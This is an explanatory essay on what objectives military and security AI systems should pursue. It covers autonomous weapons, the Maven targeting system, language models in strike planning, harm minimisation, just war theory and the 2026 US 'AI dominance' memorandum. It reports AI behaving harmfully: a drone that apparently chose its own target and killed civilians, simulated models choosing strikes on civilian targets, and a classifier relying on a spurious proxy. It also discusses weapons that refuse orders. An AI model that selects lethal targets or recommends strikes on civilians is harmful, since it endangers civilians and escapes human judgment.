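# Values and objectives for AI systems used in military and security decisions

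## What military and security AI decides, and what it means to give it an objective

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide weapons, sift surveillance data, draft plans and advise the people who give orders. Each of these systems favours some outcomes over others. A program that ranks possible air strikes, for example, needs a rule for which to put first, and that rule reflects somebody's view, perhaps unexamined, of what the fighting is for. Officers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about what that view should be and who gets to set it.

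*Frequently asked questions*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists military uses of AI ranging from weapons to cyber operations and logistics. Four uses raise the question of values most directly, because in each the software's output can affect who gets killed.

### Four kinds of use

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) bases its definition on a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches the profile, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A weapon can meet this definition without using AI, as a landmine does. Most autonomous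 weapons in service fire at missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can usually cancel the attack.

Some newer drones may choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and believe they can prove that AI chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer on board with unencrypted object-recognition code. The account comes from one side of a war, but readable code is better evidence than most such claims have. By December, *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska,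 2026) was describing Russian designs that can find, select and strike targets with no operator.

A decision-support system assesses, ranks or proposes options and leaves the decision to a human. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, list three things such a system may do: describe (flag relevant information), predict (for example, where enemy troops will move) and recommend (nominate a target or a course of action). The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live video, an operator picks one, and an algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began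 on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that this was ten times what they could have managed before.

US policy still requires a human to select every target. How much this protects anyone depends on how people treat a ranked list of targets. French, in *War and Technology*, cites a study of airline pilots who received computer-generated flight plans. When the situation was uncertain, 40 per cent of them did little or no reasoning of their own and accepted faulty recommendations, although they had the tools to check. Because of this tendency, which psychologists call automation bias, the order of the list matters even when the list is only advice.

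AI advice to political leaders in a crisis is still mostly a prospect. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that using AI to set the overall goals of a military campaign was probably more aspiration than fact, so the example here comes from a simulation. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, made AI models the "decision authority" of six fictional nations. The crisis began when a country named Oceana launched a surprise missile and air attack on its neighbour Eastland. Each nation could take up to three actions a day for 14 simulated days, with options ranging from formal peace talks to air strikes on hospitals. A person would read a real AI adviser's answer before any missiles were launched, so the simulation shows what a model might propose, not what a government would do.

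Surveillance and threat-detection systems search for people, vehicles or patterns that may signal danger. The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars reported an example, summarised in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. In their account, an early version of Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends during the 2019 US raid on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A ground commander judged the vehicle a threat and called in an attack. The attack killed the friends, and the labourer lost an arm. It is hard to know whether the strike would have happened without the detection.

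These categories overlap in practice. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an auto-fire mode, in which it engages targets on its own. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system is both a surveillance tool and a targeting tool. It reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a person they have already marked as a target reaches a given place.

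### Objective, constraint and proxy

Suppose a military staff has three strikes to choose from and a program that must rank them. The figures are invented.

| Possible strike | Importance (0–10) | Minutes until it can happen | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command bunker | 9 | 40 | 6 |
| Radar site | 6 | 25 | 0 |
| Truck depot | 4 | 10 | 2 |

An objective is what a system is built or told to achieve, and the system uses it to rank its options. For example, a system might have to rank a bunker, a depot and a radar site as targets. Given the same facts, it would put the bunker first if its objective were to hit the most important target, the depot first if it were to strike as soon as possible, and the radar site first if it were to kill the fewest civilians.

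A practical system would probably mix these considerations into one score, for example:

score = importance − 0.1 × minutes − *c* × expected civilian deaths

A programmer has to choose a value for *c*, which sets how much a civilian death counts. Choosing zero leaves the deaths out, and the bunker then scores 5, the radar site 3.5 and the depot 3. The bunker ranks highest until *c* exceeds 0.25, the value at which four civilian deaths cancel one point of importance.

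A constraint, by contrast, rules out an option however well it serves the objective. The standard example is a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and similar buildings, which US intelligence staff draw up alongside the database of possible targets. If the bunker lay beneath a listed hospital, it would be ruled out whatever its importance score. A casualty threshold, which is a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, can also act as a constraint. Browne and Bailey (2025) write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation.

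But a constraint protects only what the data describe correctly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that on the first day of the war a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The rule against striking schools was already in place, but the building had once belonged to the military base next door. A fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), US military intelligence apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

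A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people want. "Importance" in the table is a proxy. No one can measure how much the loss of one bunker shortens a war, so analysts give the bunker a number instead. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes the US use of Maven as "operational excellence" with no "causal mechanism" to connect the targets with the aims of the war. If that is right, a staff could work through the whole list without getting any closer to what its government wanted. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces such "quantification logics" back to the Vietnam War, so the problem is older than AI.

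AI systems also use proxies at a lower level, to recognise targets. French describes an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier on 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Given 60 new pictures, the classifier labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background. It had learned to use the background as a proxy because that fit its training examples. People use proxies too, but can sometimes tell when one has failed. In French's account of the US intervention in Somalia, three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor settlement turned their turrets towards an American unit. A moving turret is a good proxy for hostile intent, and the colonel's subordinates begged him to fire. He refused because something about the movement bothered him. Children then climbed out of the hatches; they had been playing in abandoned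 tanks.

### Objectives that nobody wrote down

A system that ranks or selects can't really work without an objective, even if it might seem safer to leave one out and have the system only inform. An objective that nobody states can still be implicit in the scoring rule, the training or the user's instructions.

The scoring rule is the easiest to see. CSIS describes Maven operators comparing ways to strike a target by time, distance and fuel. CSIS calls these "operational constraints", but they serve to rank options as well as exclude them. They are only examples, and Maven may well display other factors. But a program that ranked options by these three alone would have a definite objective, to minimize time, distance and fuel, whether or not its makers had discussed one.

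The other two places matter most for language models. A language model is an AI that is trained on text and can answer and act on written instructions. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts its example text well. For the largest models, the examples include web pages, books and code. Developers then train the model further to favour the kinds of answer they want, and a defence supplier may add another round on military material. When the model is used, it receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. A system prompt may assign a role, describe a situation, forbid certain answers or fix the form of the reply. Anthropic's language model, Claude, has been used in Maven, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*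 relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. According to Defense One, Claude does not itself recommend targets and mainly links Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use. Both accounts could be true if older parts of Maven do the ranking.

Drinkall's simulation shows the separate effects of instructions and training. Each model received a profile of a nation and a system prompt with instructions to consider that nation's objectives. A few sentences of background were enough to give the same software opposite goals. Oceana's profile describes a country that sees "military dominance as the clearest path to regional security", while Nemoris's describes a mediator trying to stop the war from spreading.

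Three models given identical prompts produced different results. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are a poor guide to what an army would get today. But because the prompts were the same, the gap has to come from the models themselves, and so from decisions their developers made, probably without thinking of air strikes. French quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's view that choices about which data to use are "fundamentally moral".

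When an officer asks a language model for the best option, something about the system puts one option ahead of the rest. "Objective" may be too strong a word for this tendency, because the model may have no single stable ranking and a change of wording can change its answer. That is a reason for caution about saying what any model is "for".

### The rules of war

Two separate bodies of law bear on all this. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs how armed forces may fight once fighting has begun. Three of its rules come up constantly, and the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out:

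- Distinction: attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm expected from it would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, and in any event to minimise it.

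In the table above, all three targets are military, so distinction excludes none of them. Under proportionality, planners must judge whether six civilian deaths are excessive for the loss of that particular bunker, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Even if the deaths are not excessive, planners must still take precautions. If a strike at night would be expected to kill one civilian instead of six, and waiting is feasible, they should wait. The ICRC told the United Nations that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

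A different body of rules governs when a state may go to war. The United Nations Charter generally allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. These rules are independent of those on conduct in war, so an army can observe distinction, proportionality and precautions in every strike of a war that its government had no right to start. A system that filters out unlawful strikes would serve that army as well as it would serve the defender.

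### Five candidate objectives

The main proposals for what such systems should pursue are these:

- Harm minimisation: the system should favour whatever causes or allows the least violence and suffering, once someone has specified whose suffering and over what period.
- Military advantage or dominance: it should help its own side win, or secure lasting superiority over rivals, an aim that the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 embraces.
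- Deterrence and stability: it should help to prevent attacks by making them too costly, and keep crises from growing into wars.
- Compliance with law: it should propose or carry out only what the law permits.
- Obedience to human command: it should do what the people with authority over it intend.

They can be combined, with one as the objective and another as a constraint. Browne and Bailey do this by defining an "aligned" military AI as one whose objectives and behaviour fit the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. This is a workable engineering standard, but it leaves open which goals commanders should set.

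The answer may also depend on the level at which a system works. A shipboard gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act and one narrow task, so "destroy the missile unless the supervisor cancels" is close to a complete objective for it. People higher up have already decided why the ship is there. An AI adviser to a head of government can't rely on such a decision, because its advice may help to make it. If it ranked options by their chance of winning the next exchange of fire, it could recommend a first strike in a crisis that both sides would rather end by talking. Planning systems fall somewhere in between. Thunderforge, a US project to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames for commands in Europe and the Pacific, takes its aims from people higher up, but the plans it drafts determine which choices commanders see. It is much less clear whether it should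 rank those plans by a narrow objective, like the gun's, or consider the wider aims of policy, as the adviser should.

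## Minimising violence and suffering as the objective

Harm minimisation seems a natural objective for a military system because almost everyone agrees that less violence is better than more. However, people disagree about which harms the system should count.

### What to count

Suppose an army can take a town in two ways (the figures are invented). A ground assault would kill 10 civilians and 200 soldiers, counting both sides. Air strikes would kill 40 civilians and 100 soldiers. A system that minimises civilian deaths would choose the assault, while one that minimises all deaths would choose the air strikes, which would kill 140 people rather than 210. If the air strikes would also drive 20,000 people from their homes, about 286 people would be displaced for each of the 70 lives saved. A system that minimises suffering, including injury and displacement, can't choose until somebody decides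 whether saving those lives justifies the displacement.

All three systems would prefer to leave the town alone if nobody would die as a result. A system told to use the least force that the mission needs would not consider this option, because it assumes the town must be captured and minimises only the force used to capture it.

Different thinkers hold these versions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), wants machines that harm fewer civilians. According to the legal scholars Bohrer and Osiel, the philosopher David Luban values soldiers' and civilians' lives equally, which comes close to counting all deaths alike. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, counts nearly every kind of harm a war does, including the pain of soldiers who don't want to fight and damage to the world economy. But he denies that the least harmful choice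 is always right. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, defends the least-force version.

Reducing non-combatant deaths is easily confused with reducing total deaths. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, describe Arkin's test as whether fewer lives would be lost. But Arkin writes about non-combatants, so a machine could pass his test while killing more soldiers.

### Arkin's humanitarian case

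Arkin's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will use autonomous robots in them.
2. Soldiers often mistreat civilians, and training has not stopped them.
3. Fear, anger and haste cause much of this, and a machine need not have them. Because it need not protect itself, it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
4. Machines will have better sensors than soldiers and will combine more information, faster.
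5. So machines could one day harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, and engineers should try to build them.

He doesn't expect perfection. A robot only has to do better than the soldiers it replaces, and he thinks that is a low bar.

His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported damaging property, or hitting or kicking a civilian, when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. People were describing their own conduct, so the true rates may well be higher. But rates of assault and property damage are a poor guide to civilian deaths, many of which are caused by strikes planned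 calmly from a distance. The attack on the school in Minab seems to have resulted from an out-of-date record, and a calmer attacker would have made the same mistake.

The best part of the argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast has a few seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb. A robot can let the car come, and if there is a bomb, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) concludes that a machine should value civilian lives above its own existence, and that self-defence can never justify its killing a civilian.

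Removing fear for survival removes only one cause of civilian deaths. Somebody still has to build the machine to be careful, and Arkin and colleagues concede that nobody guarantees this. The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia had no fear for its survival, and it was designed to crash into things. Safety isn't enough to make humans careful either. Pilots of remotely controlled drones sit thousands of kilometres from danger, yet Arkin cites abuses with those aircraft and worries that distance produces "numbed killing".

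Using a machine to make such decisions may also remove useful human feelings. The colonel in Somalia who spared the children in the tanks acted on an unease he couldn't explain. A machine would not have felt that unease, although one that didn't need to protect itself could also have waited.

Arkin also hopes that machines will avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The image classifier that took snow for a sign of wolves shows that machines have their own version of this problem. Even a machine that correctly recognises a rifle must still judge whether the man holding it is a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or somebody about to surrender. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, defends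 such weapons in principle, but found few if any settings at the time in which they would consistently distinguish fighters from civilians better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but it is much less clear how far that helps with judging a person's intentions.

Arkin's proposals are narrower than his reputation suggests. Arkin (2015) would limit autonomous weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, in wars between states and not in counterinsurgencies, where fighting takes place among civilians. The weapons would work alongside soldiers, and he wanted a moratorium until research showed whether they would help. Arkin has written that the technology should be banned if it can't reduce harm to civilians. His case is therefore testable in principle, by comparing civilian deaths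 caused by machines and by soldiers in similar conditions, but the armies that hold those data have an interest in the result.

Arkin wants to build military robots to reduce harm, but in the design that he and his colleagues describe, the robot pursues a mission under constraints and does not have reducing harm as its objective. The rules of engagement for the mission set out what the robot must attack, and the law of war sets out what it must not attack. A component that Arkin calls an "ethical governor" enforces such limits. The robot may still kill civilians as a side effect of a lawful attack, but Arkin hopes that fewer will die because it will keep to the constraints better than soldiers do.

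### Machines that disable, and machines that refuse

Wood accepts Arkin's premises for the sake of argument but draws a different conclusion. If a robot aims better than any soldier, and can move closer because its loss matters little, it rarely needs to kill anyone. Armies usually win by causing casualties, and in military usage a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, including the wounded. Wood therefore argues that the robot should aim at the arms, legs or lower torso, and should ask a human when killing is necessary. Wood finds support in the law, which prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

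A robot might be able to tell a soldier from a civilian but not be accurate enough to hit a running man in the knee. Defenders of lethal robots can use this to answer the objection that machines as good as promised needn't kill, and that the humanitarian case for them weakens if they fall short. A wounded man may also keep shooting, and wounds kill where there are no doctors. Wood accepts that if lethal machines fought more effectively, the ban on unnecessary harm would not by itself rule them out. Asking a human requires a radio link, which the enemy may jam.

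In *Should autonomous robots be pacifists?* (2013), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that if people build autonomous robots at all, they should program them not to kill human beings intentionally or to take part in war. His reason is partly that people ought to be pacifists themselves, and so ought not to build machines that kill for them.

Tonkens's rule is a constraint, and it can conflict with harm minimisation. If a gunman is about to shoot ten hostages and a robot has a clear shot, a harm-minimising robot would fire, but a pacifist one would not. The pacifist robot will never deliberately kill the wrong person, and no one can guarantee that of the harm-minimising robot. But it lowers the death toll of a war only if the army that owns it fights less as a result. Most generals would probably send soldiers or a less constrained machine instead, and a rival could exploit the restraint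 of an army that relied on pacifist robots. A pacifist robot might still carry the wounded or clear mines, if Tonkens's rule doesn't count that as taking part in the war.

Many people who reject pacifism would like a weapon that refuses some orders, such as an order to fire at a target near a crowd. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026), objects that commanders aren't really obeying the law if a machine stops them from breaking it, because the choice is no longer theirs. That is probably right about the commanders, but the refusal would still protect the people in the crowd.

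### How far ahead to count

Suppose a country under attack has three options, and a system must recommend the one with the fewest deaths. The figures are again invented. The later deaths include people an occupying army would kill.

| Option | Deaths in the first month | Later deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Limited defence | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Heavy attack | 3,000 | 100 | 3,100 |

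Given the same objective and the same facts, the system recommends surrender (0 deaths) if its time horizon is one month, and limited defence (1,500 deaths) if the horizon is long enough to include all the consequences. A designer could easily set the horizon without noticing. For instance, Drinkall's simulated crisis ran for 14 days, and a system trained on the outcomes of such a game would learn nothing about what happens after that.

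Counting deaths over a long horizon requires forecasts, which are unreliable. Suppose surrender leads to 5,000 deaths with probability *p* and to none otherwise, while the other figures are certain. The expected toll of surrender is then 5,000 × *p*, which is below the 1,500 deaths from fighting whenever *p* is less than 0.3. Raising the estimated chance of a massacre from 25 to 35 per cent would therefore change an adviser's recommendation from surrender to fighting. Nobody can predict the behaviour of an occupying army that precisely, and the invader has a strong incentive to make a massacre seem less likely.

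The argument for heavy attack is that it ends the war sooner. The Prussian general von Moltke thought that the greatest kindness in war was to end it quickly. In the table, heavy attack saves 400 more lives later than limited defence, but causes 2,000 more deaths in the first month. Some other figures would favour it. The philosopher Michael Walzer replied to von Moltke that breaking the rules shortens a war only if the other side doesn't respond in kind, so there is no general rule over a series of wars. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, quote the exchange to show how little anyone can calculate about future wars.

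Seth Lazar, in his entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it an open question how far ahead a system should look. No time horizon would resolve the bloodless invasion objection, which David Rodin made well known. If an invader will kill nobody, now or later, so long as nobody resists, then surrender causes no deaths over any period, and a system that counts deaths must recommend it. Yet most people think that a nation may fight to keep its independence.

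One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies resistance by considering only deaths, because nobody can know that an invasion will be bloodless, and giving in may encourage the next one. Another says that citizens have an interest in governing themselves, which becomes worth killing for when enough of them share it. This oddly implies that large countries have a stronger right to defend themselves than small ones. But it accounts for the harm of living under foreign rule, which a system that tracks only deaths and injuries would miss.

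### Where the lowest count goes wrong

Just war theory is the main tradition of thought about when and how it is right to fight. It gives weight to consequences but, as Hurka explains, doesn't simply add them up. Sometimes it agrees with the objective of minimising violence and suffering. If removing a dictator would kill 10,000 civilians, and the dictator would otherwise kill 100,000, the war saves 90,000 lives on balance and has a just cause.

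Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Britain fought to take them back. About 900 people died over a territory with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. A system counting those deaths would have advised Britain to let the islands go. Hurka thinks the islands alone may not have justified the war's harms, and that deterring later aggressors perhaps did more to justify it. A system designed to minimise harm could support the war for that reason too, but only if someone had estimated how many future invasions it would prevent.

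If nothing limits the options it considers, a system that minimises suffering could also recommend actions outside the question a defence ministry asked. The United States could have spent the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on development aid to Africa, and the aid might well have done more good. Hurka says this makes the war wrong on a purely consequentialist view. Just war theory compares a war only with other ways of achieving the war's aims. A planning system would need the same restriction, and whoever wrote it would be deciding whose suffering the system ignores.

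#### Own soldiers and enemy civilians

An army can attack a building with a raid that would kill three of its soldiers and one civilian, or with an air strike that would kill five civilians and no soldiers. If all lives count equally, the raid is better because it kills four people instead of five. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, who wrote about Israel's code of military ethics, would put the soldiers first when they fight terrorists on ground that their state doesn't control. Walzer (2016) reads their position as requiring soldiers to accept no additional risk in such conditions. Walzer and Avishai Margalit hold that a commander should treat the civilians as if they were citizens of the commander's own state, and few armies would bomb five of their own citizens to spare their soldiers a raid. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* examines this view. The traditional view,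 as the philosopher Jeff McMahan describes it, is that soldiers must accept greater risk to spare civilians up to some threshold, though its adherents disagree about where that threshold lies.

Robots would make this easier, which is a point in Arkin's favour. If a robot carries out the raid, no soldiers die, and all these writers can agree on it. But a robot that fights beside soldiers must still decide how many civilians to endanger to protect them.

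#### Whose death counts, and for how much

Armies give enemy soldiers' deaths very little weight. Hurka says that, on standard military views, killing a hundred or even a thousand enemy soldiers to save one of one's own is not disproportionate. Philosophers explain this by saying that enemy soldiers are liable to be killed, meaning that they have lost the usual right not to be attacked. On Walzer's traditional account, soldiers on either side may kill one another, whatever their cause. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar, 2017) describes how revisionists led by McMahan have undermined Walzer's defence of this equality. Revisionists typically hold that soldiers who fight justly for a just cause have done nothing to lose their rights. If they are correct, the weight of a soldier's death depends on which side is in the right. An AI system can't detect that with sensors,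 and each army would presumably program it with the answer that favours its own side.

#### Killing a few to save many

Suppose that killing a general's five relatives would make the general surrender and save 1,000 lives, while bombing the general's ammunition depot would save 900 and kill five neighbours. A system that minimises harm would kill the relatives. Just war theory forbids this because their deaths are the means of forcing the surrender. The neighbours' deaths are a side effect that the attackers foresee but don't intend, and the theory allows them if they are proportionate to what the attack achieves. Even if a machine has no intentions, a designer could partly build in this distinction by having it check whether a plan would still succeed if the civilians survived, as the depot plan would but the plan to kill the relatives would not.

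A low death toll can also be unfair when nobody intends any deaths. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which lowers the expected deaths to 20. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which lowers the expected deaths to 11 (1 + 10). The second policy has the lowest expected toll, but it makes a million people run five times their original risk for the benefit of others.

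Simpson and Müller would permit autonomous weapons only if the enemy's civilians run less risk than they would from an all-human army, and only if that risk is as low as the technology can make it. Those civilians would gain, though less than the attacker's soldiers, whose risk would disappear. This seems a better test than total harm, because the people who bear the danger could accept it for reasons of their own.

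### May a machine choose who dies?

Some people think no casualty figure could settle whether machines should choose whom to kill. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues that a decision to end a human life "requires a conscience". Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, takes up Pope Leo XIV's call, in a May 2026 encyclical, to "disarm" AI. The essay argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks a person, somebody may have authorised its use, but nobody at that moment knows what will be lost and chooses to kill. On this view, accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because using a weapon that hits only lawful targets still treats people as things to process.

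Kahn replies with a series of cases. An officer fighting a just war must capture a position. The only company available would probably fail to spare civilians, but the officer also has advanced machines that would spare them. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines, and must use them if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities. Opponents could answer that the problem is the company, so in another case the officer has a good one. The machines are still better at telling civilians from fighters, and Kahn thinks the officer must use them unless there is some other reason not to.

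He is willing to grant that killing enemy soldiers by machine expresses contempt for them, as if they were vermin. But he considers this a lesser wrong than exposing civilians to injury and death that the officer could have prevented. He says he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically", and much of his argument depends on it.

Another reply questions whether autonomous weapons are special. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, thinks the case for them in restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, but argues that respect for the enemy's humanity still supports a ban. A response, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), finds no real difference on this point between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. Artillery crews, for example, fire at map references and never see whom they kill. This has some force, but somebody chose the map reference, whereas nobody chooses the particular victim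 of a weapon that works from a target profile. Nobody chooses the particular victim of an anti-personnel landmine either, and most states have agreed to ban those.

The disagreement is about whether the wrong that Owuamanam describes can be weighed against lives at all. If it can't, it acts as a constraint on harm minimisation, which may rank only the options in which a human chooses each person to be attacked. If machines would kill 10 civilians where soldiers would kill 15, five more civilians die under this constraint, and its defenders ought to say so. The constraint is also less demanding than it sounds, because a decision-support system formally satisfies it even if an officer approves its ranked list of targets without much thought. That officer makes the choice but hardly exercises the conscience that Owuamanam asks for.

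### Whether cleaner force makes war more frequent

A weapon that reduces deaths in each war could still increase total deaths by making war more likely. Blanchard and Taddeo trace this argument through several writers. Keith Abney fears that robots expected to reduce casualties will make war more tempting to political leaders. Noel Sharkey argues that leaders fear the "body-bag count", the sight of their own dead coming home, so fewer body bags would give them fewer reasons not to start a war. Peter Asaro thinks the danger is greatest in democracies, where leaders have to win over an unwilling public. Even *Military robotics and the robotics community’s responsibility*, an article sympathetic to military robots, lists a lower threshold for entering war among the objections to them.

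Total deaths are the number of wars multiplied by the average deaths in each, so a weapon that halves the deaths per war saves no lives overall if it also doubles the number of wars. Simpson and Müller's test can miss this effect because it compares risks within a war. If autonomous weapons cut civilians' risk in each war by 40 per cent but doubled the number of wars, they would pass the test for civilians every time, even though civilians' overall risk would rise by 20 per cent.

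Blanchard and Taddeo find three weaknesses in the argument. First, nobody has a reliable way to add up costs over a series of future wars, each of which affects the next. Second, people confuse the precision of a weapon with the proportionality of a war, though an army can fight a pointless war with precise weapons. Third, the argument depends on "war" keeping the same meaning, when new weapons have often changed what counts as war. These are good reasons not to treat the prediction as a finding of just war theory, but they cast much less doubt on the prediction itself, and Blanchard and Taddeo are careful not to say that it won't come true.

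Sharkey argues that leaders are tempted by the prospect of saving their own soldiers. The benefit Arkin describes goes to civilians, most of them on the other side. A weapon could protect an army's own soldiers without sparing civilians, and armies have a stronger motive to buy that kind of weapon. Owuamanam expects the burden to fall on people who can neither build such weapons nor counter them, and cites the Maxim gun, an early machine gun that led to massacres in colonial Africa rather than cleaner battles. This gap in capability may not last, since armed drones have spread from fewer than ten countries in 2010 to more than forty. If both sides have autonomous weapons, leaders on each side might find it easier to start a war, though they would also have more to fear from retaliation.

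A harm-minimising adviser could in principle take all this into account, but it would have to include the wars that become more likely because its own government now sees little to lose in using force, including wars that later governments might start. Its designers would have to supply an estimate of that added risk, and nobody knows what it should be.

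## Military advantage and dominance as the objective

Armies usually buy AI to win wars rather than to reduce suffering. This aim can be defended morally, because a government that loses a war may be unable to protect anybody. But "winning" can mean several things, and a system that pursues one may do badly at the others.

### What counts as winning

Success in a mission means completing a set task, such as destroying a bridge. Victory in a war means a government gets the political result it fought for. Parity means neither side can expect to beat the other. Dominance means superiority over rivals that lasts between wars and after them.

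English archers destroyed a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415, but France won the Hundred Years' War in about 1453. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon has named a drone project after the battle. When the defence secretary explained the name, he did not mention how the war ended. A country can also win a war without dominance, as when a small country drives out an invader that remains far stronger.

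*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of dominance, "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries in most contests, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their power grids, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from trying to destroy them. Those weapons would not deter a state with a strategic monopoly, which might come from a missile defence that stopped every incoming warhead.

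### The American strategy

The clearest official statement of dominance as an aim is a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued on 9 January 2026. It commits the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, to "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". It quotes a presidential order that treats AI dominance as a means to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, but the memorandum includes no measure of any of the three.

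The required measures mostly cover speed and use. The department's AI office must report every month on how quickly the leading projects deploy and complete an operational cycle. It must rank a wider group of projects "by speed and impact", and get new commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. It must also measure how much the systems are used and what "mission impact" they have, and future decisions about which projects to fund will depend largely on these two measures.

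The department wants AI to make its fighters "more lethal and efficient" and to "compound the lethality" of the armed forces, but it gives no measure of lethality. An army could become more lethal by hitting the right targets more often or simply by killing more people. The memorandum leaves the choice between these to whoever eventually defines "mission impact".

Use is much easier to count than impact. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, daily users of GenAI.mil, the department's main platform for language models, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. That is a large success by the memorandum's usage measure, but it doesn't show whether the United States is more likely to win a war. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success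 by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, since "mission impact" is also on the memorandum's list of measures and a tool can only help if people use it. Still, the department will probably give more weight to the measure that is easier to count.

The most disputed sentence in the memorandum says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department doesn't define alignment. If it uses the word roughly as Browne and Bailey do, it is accepting some risk that systems won't do what commanders want, in return for having them sooner.

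Putting speed first is sometimes sensible. A unit that faces drone attacks every day would rather have a jammer that works most of the time now than a better one in two years, because soldiers will die during the wait. But the memorandum ranks the risks of delay and misalignment the same way for everything from office software to Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A misaligned targeting system could hit a school, a far greater harm than the time a misaligned office assistant would waste.

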